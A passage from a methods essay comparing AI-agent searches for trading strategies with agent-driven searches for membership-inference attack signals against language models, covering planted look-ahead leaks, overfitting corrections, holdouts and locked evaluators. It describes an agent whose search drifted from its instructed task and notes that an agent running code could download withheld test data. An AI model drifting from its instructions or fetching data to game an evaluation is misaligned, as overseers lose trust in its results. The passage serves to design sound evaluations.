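But a strategy that fails to be certified may still have value. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all found strategies that made money on the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. Over four years, a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is 1.2 standard errors above zero, and it would take about 11 years of data for it to be two standard errors above. Buying and holding the stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same four years, so the period was too short to certify that either.

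### A leak that passes both tests

To check whether these corrections could detect cheating, Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return, which no real trader could know. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the design period and 51.5 on the held-out period. It passed both the Deflated Sharpe ratio check, with a value of 1.00, and the test for backtest overfitting.

A multiplicity correction (any correction for the number of attempts) tests only whether luck could explain the score. Luck doesn't explain a Sharpe ratio of 35, and the leak works equally well in every half of the data. Bailey and colleagues note that their method can't detect whether a backtest used information unavailable at the time. An attack signal that exploits a difference in dates or length between members and non-members would pass the correction for the same reason.

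Gencay's remedy was to exclude the leaky feature from those the agent could choose. A similar restriction could keep an attack signal from using a label or a date field, but the signal could still reflect differences between the texts, because nearly anything computed from a model's output also depends on the text.

Run 2 in Shin's study may have a subtler leak. Most of its gain came from a final step that corrects each forecast by 80% of the estimated error for the previous quarter in the series. The evaluator treats that quarter's growth figure as known. If the forecasters had to answer several quarters ahead, the figure might not have existed yet, and the rule would use future information in both periods. Comparing the survey dates with the figures' publication dates would show whether this happened.

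### Later data or a random half?

A random half comes from the same population as the search data, so apart from sampling noise, a drop in the winner's score is due to selection. Later data is a stricter test because the world may also have changed, but a failure is harder to interpret, since either selection or that change could have caused it.

The Sharpe ratio of buying and holding all the stocks fell from 1.15 to 0.60 between Gencay's two periods, even though this strategy involved no search. The Sharpe ratio of the agent's winning strategy fell by 1.51. If all 102 strategies had been equally good, with independent errors, selection would explain about 1.12 of that drop on average. The remaining 0.39 is less than the held-out score's standard error of 0.50, so it could be noise or a change in the market.

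A researcher can separate selection inflation from the effect of changes over time by testing the winning attack signal on both a random held-out half and later data. Suppose the signal has an AUC of 0.62 on the search set, 0.58 on the held-out half and 0.55 on the later data. If there are enough items to make these scores precise, 0.04 of the drop is inflation and the other 0.03 comes from whatever changed between the earlier and later data. The later test needs a newer model as well as newer texts, because a text written after a model's training can't be a member.

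Later data may also be less new to the agent than it seems. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, note that a language model trained in 2024 already has information about how stocks moved in 2018 to 2020. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that many trading agents' impressive returns disappear when the agents are tested on data from after the period covered by the model's training data. Shin acknowledges the same risk for the 2017 to 2025 holdout. Memory of those years would probably help a trading agent more than an agent choosing how to weight 23 forecasters, and Gencay's agents failed despite any such help.

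### What an attack search could copy

An attack search could use Shin's locked evaluator almost unchanged. The agent would edit one file containing the signal, and a separate program would hold the labels, run the signal and return the AUC. Any change to another file would count as a failed attempt. The held-out items should be stored where the agent can't reach them. Shin also recommends cutting off internet access, because an agent that can run code could download the missing data.

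Locking the evaluator doesn't keep an agent's search to its intended purpose. In the contract, Shin told the agent not to combine peLASSO with other methods, but also suggested combining near-misses or trying more radical ideas if progress stalled. Run 2 ended with a rule that ranks forecasters and corrects for recent errors, which is far from the original task. An instruction to detect memorisation would be just as hard to enforce.

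The full log lets readers see such drift, for example by finding the point at which a signal began to measure text length. It should contain the code of every attempt, including crashes and discarded signals. Gencay's ledger records every strategy because each has to pass through the same evaluator, whereas a count kept by hand can miss attempts. Even such a ledger omits trials run before it began. Gencay entered a personal trading system as a single trial, although any tuning during its development would have added more.

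Researchers should test on the held-out data only once, after the search has ended. If the holdout played no part in the search, its result doesn't need correcting for the number of trials, which answers Bailey and colleagues' objection that holdouts ignore that number. Their objection to small holdouts is stronger, as Shin's 36 quarters illustrate. Small holdouts are less of a problem for attack researchers, who can often collect thousands more texts, than for economists, who must wait nine years for another 36 quarters.
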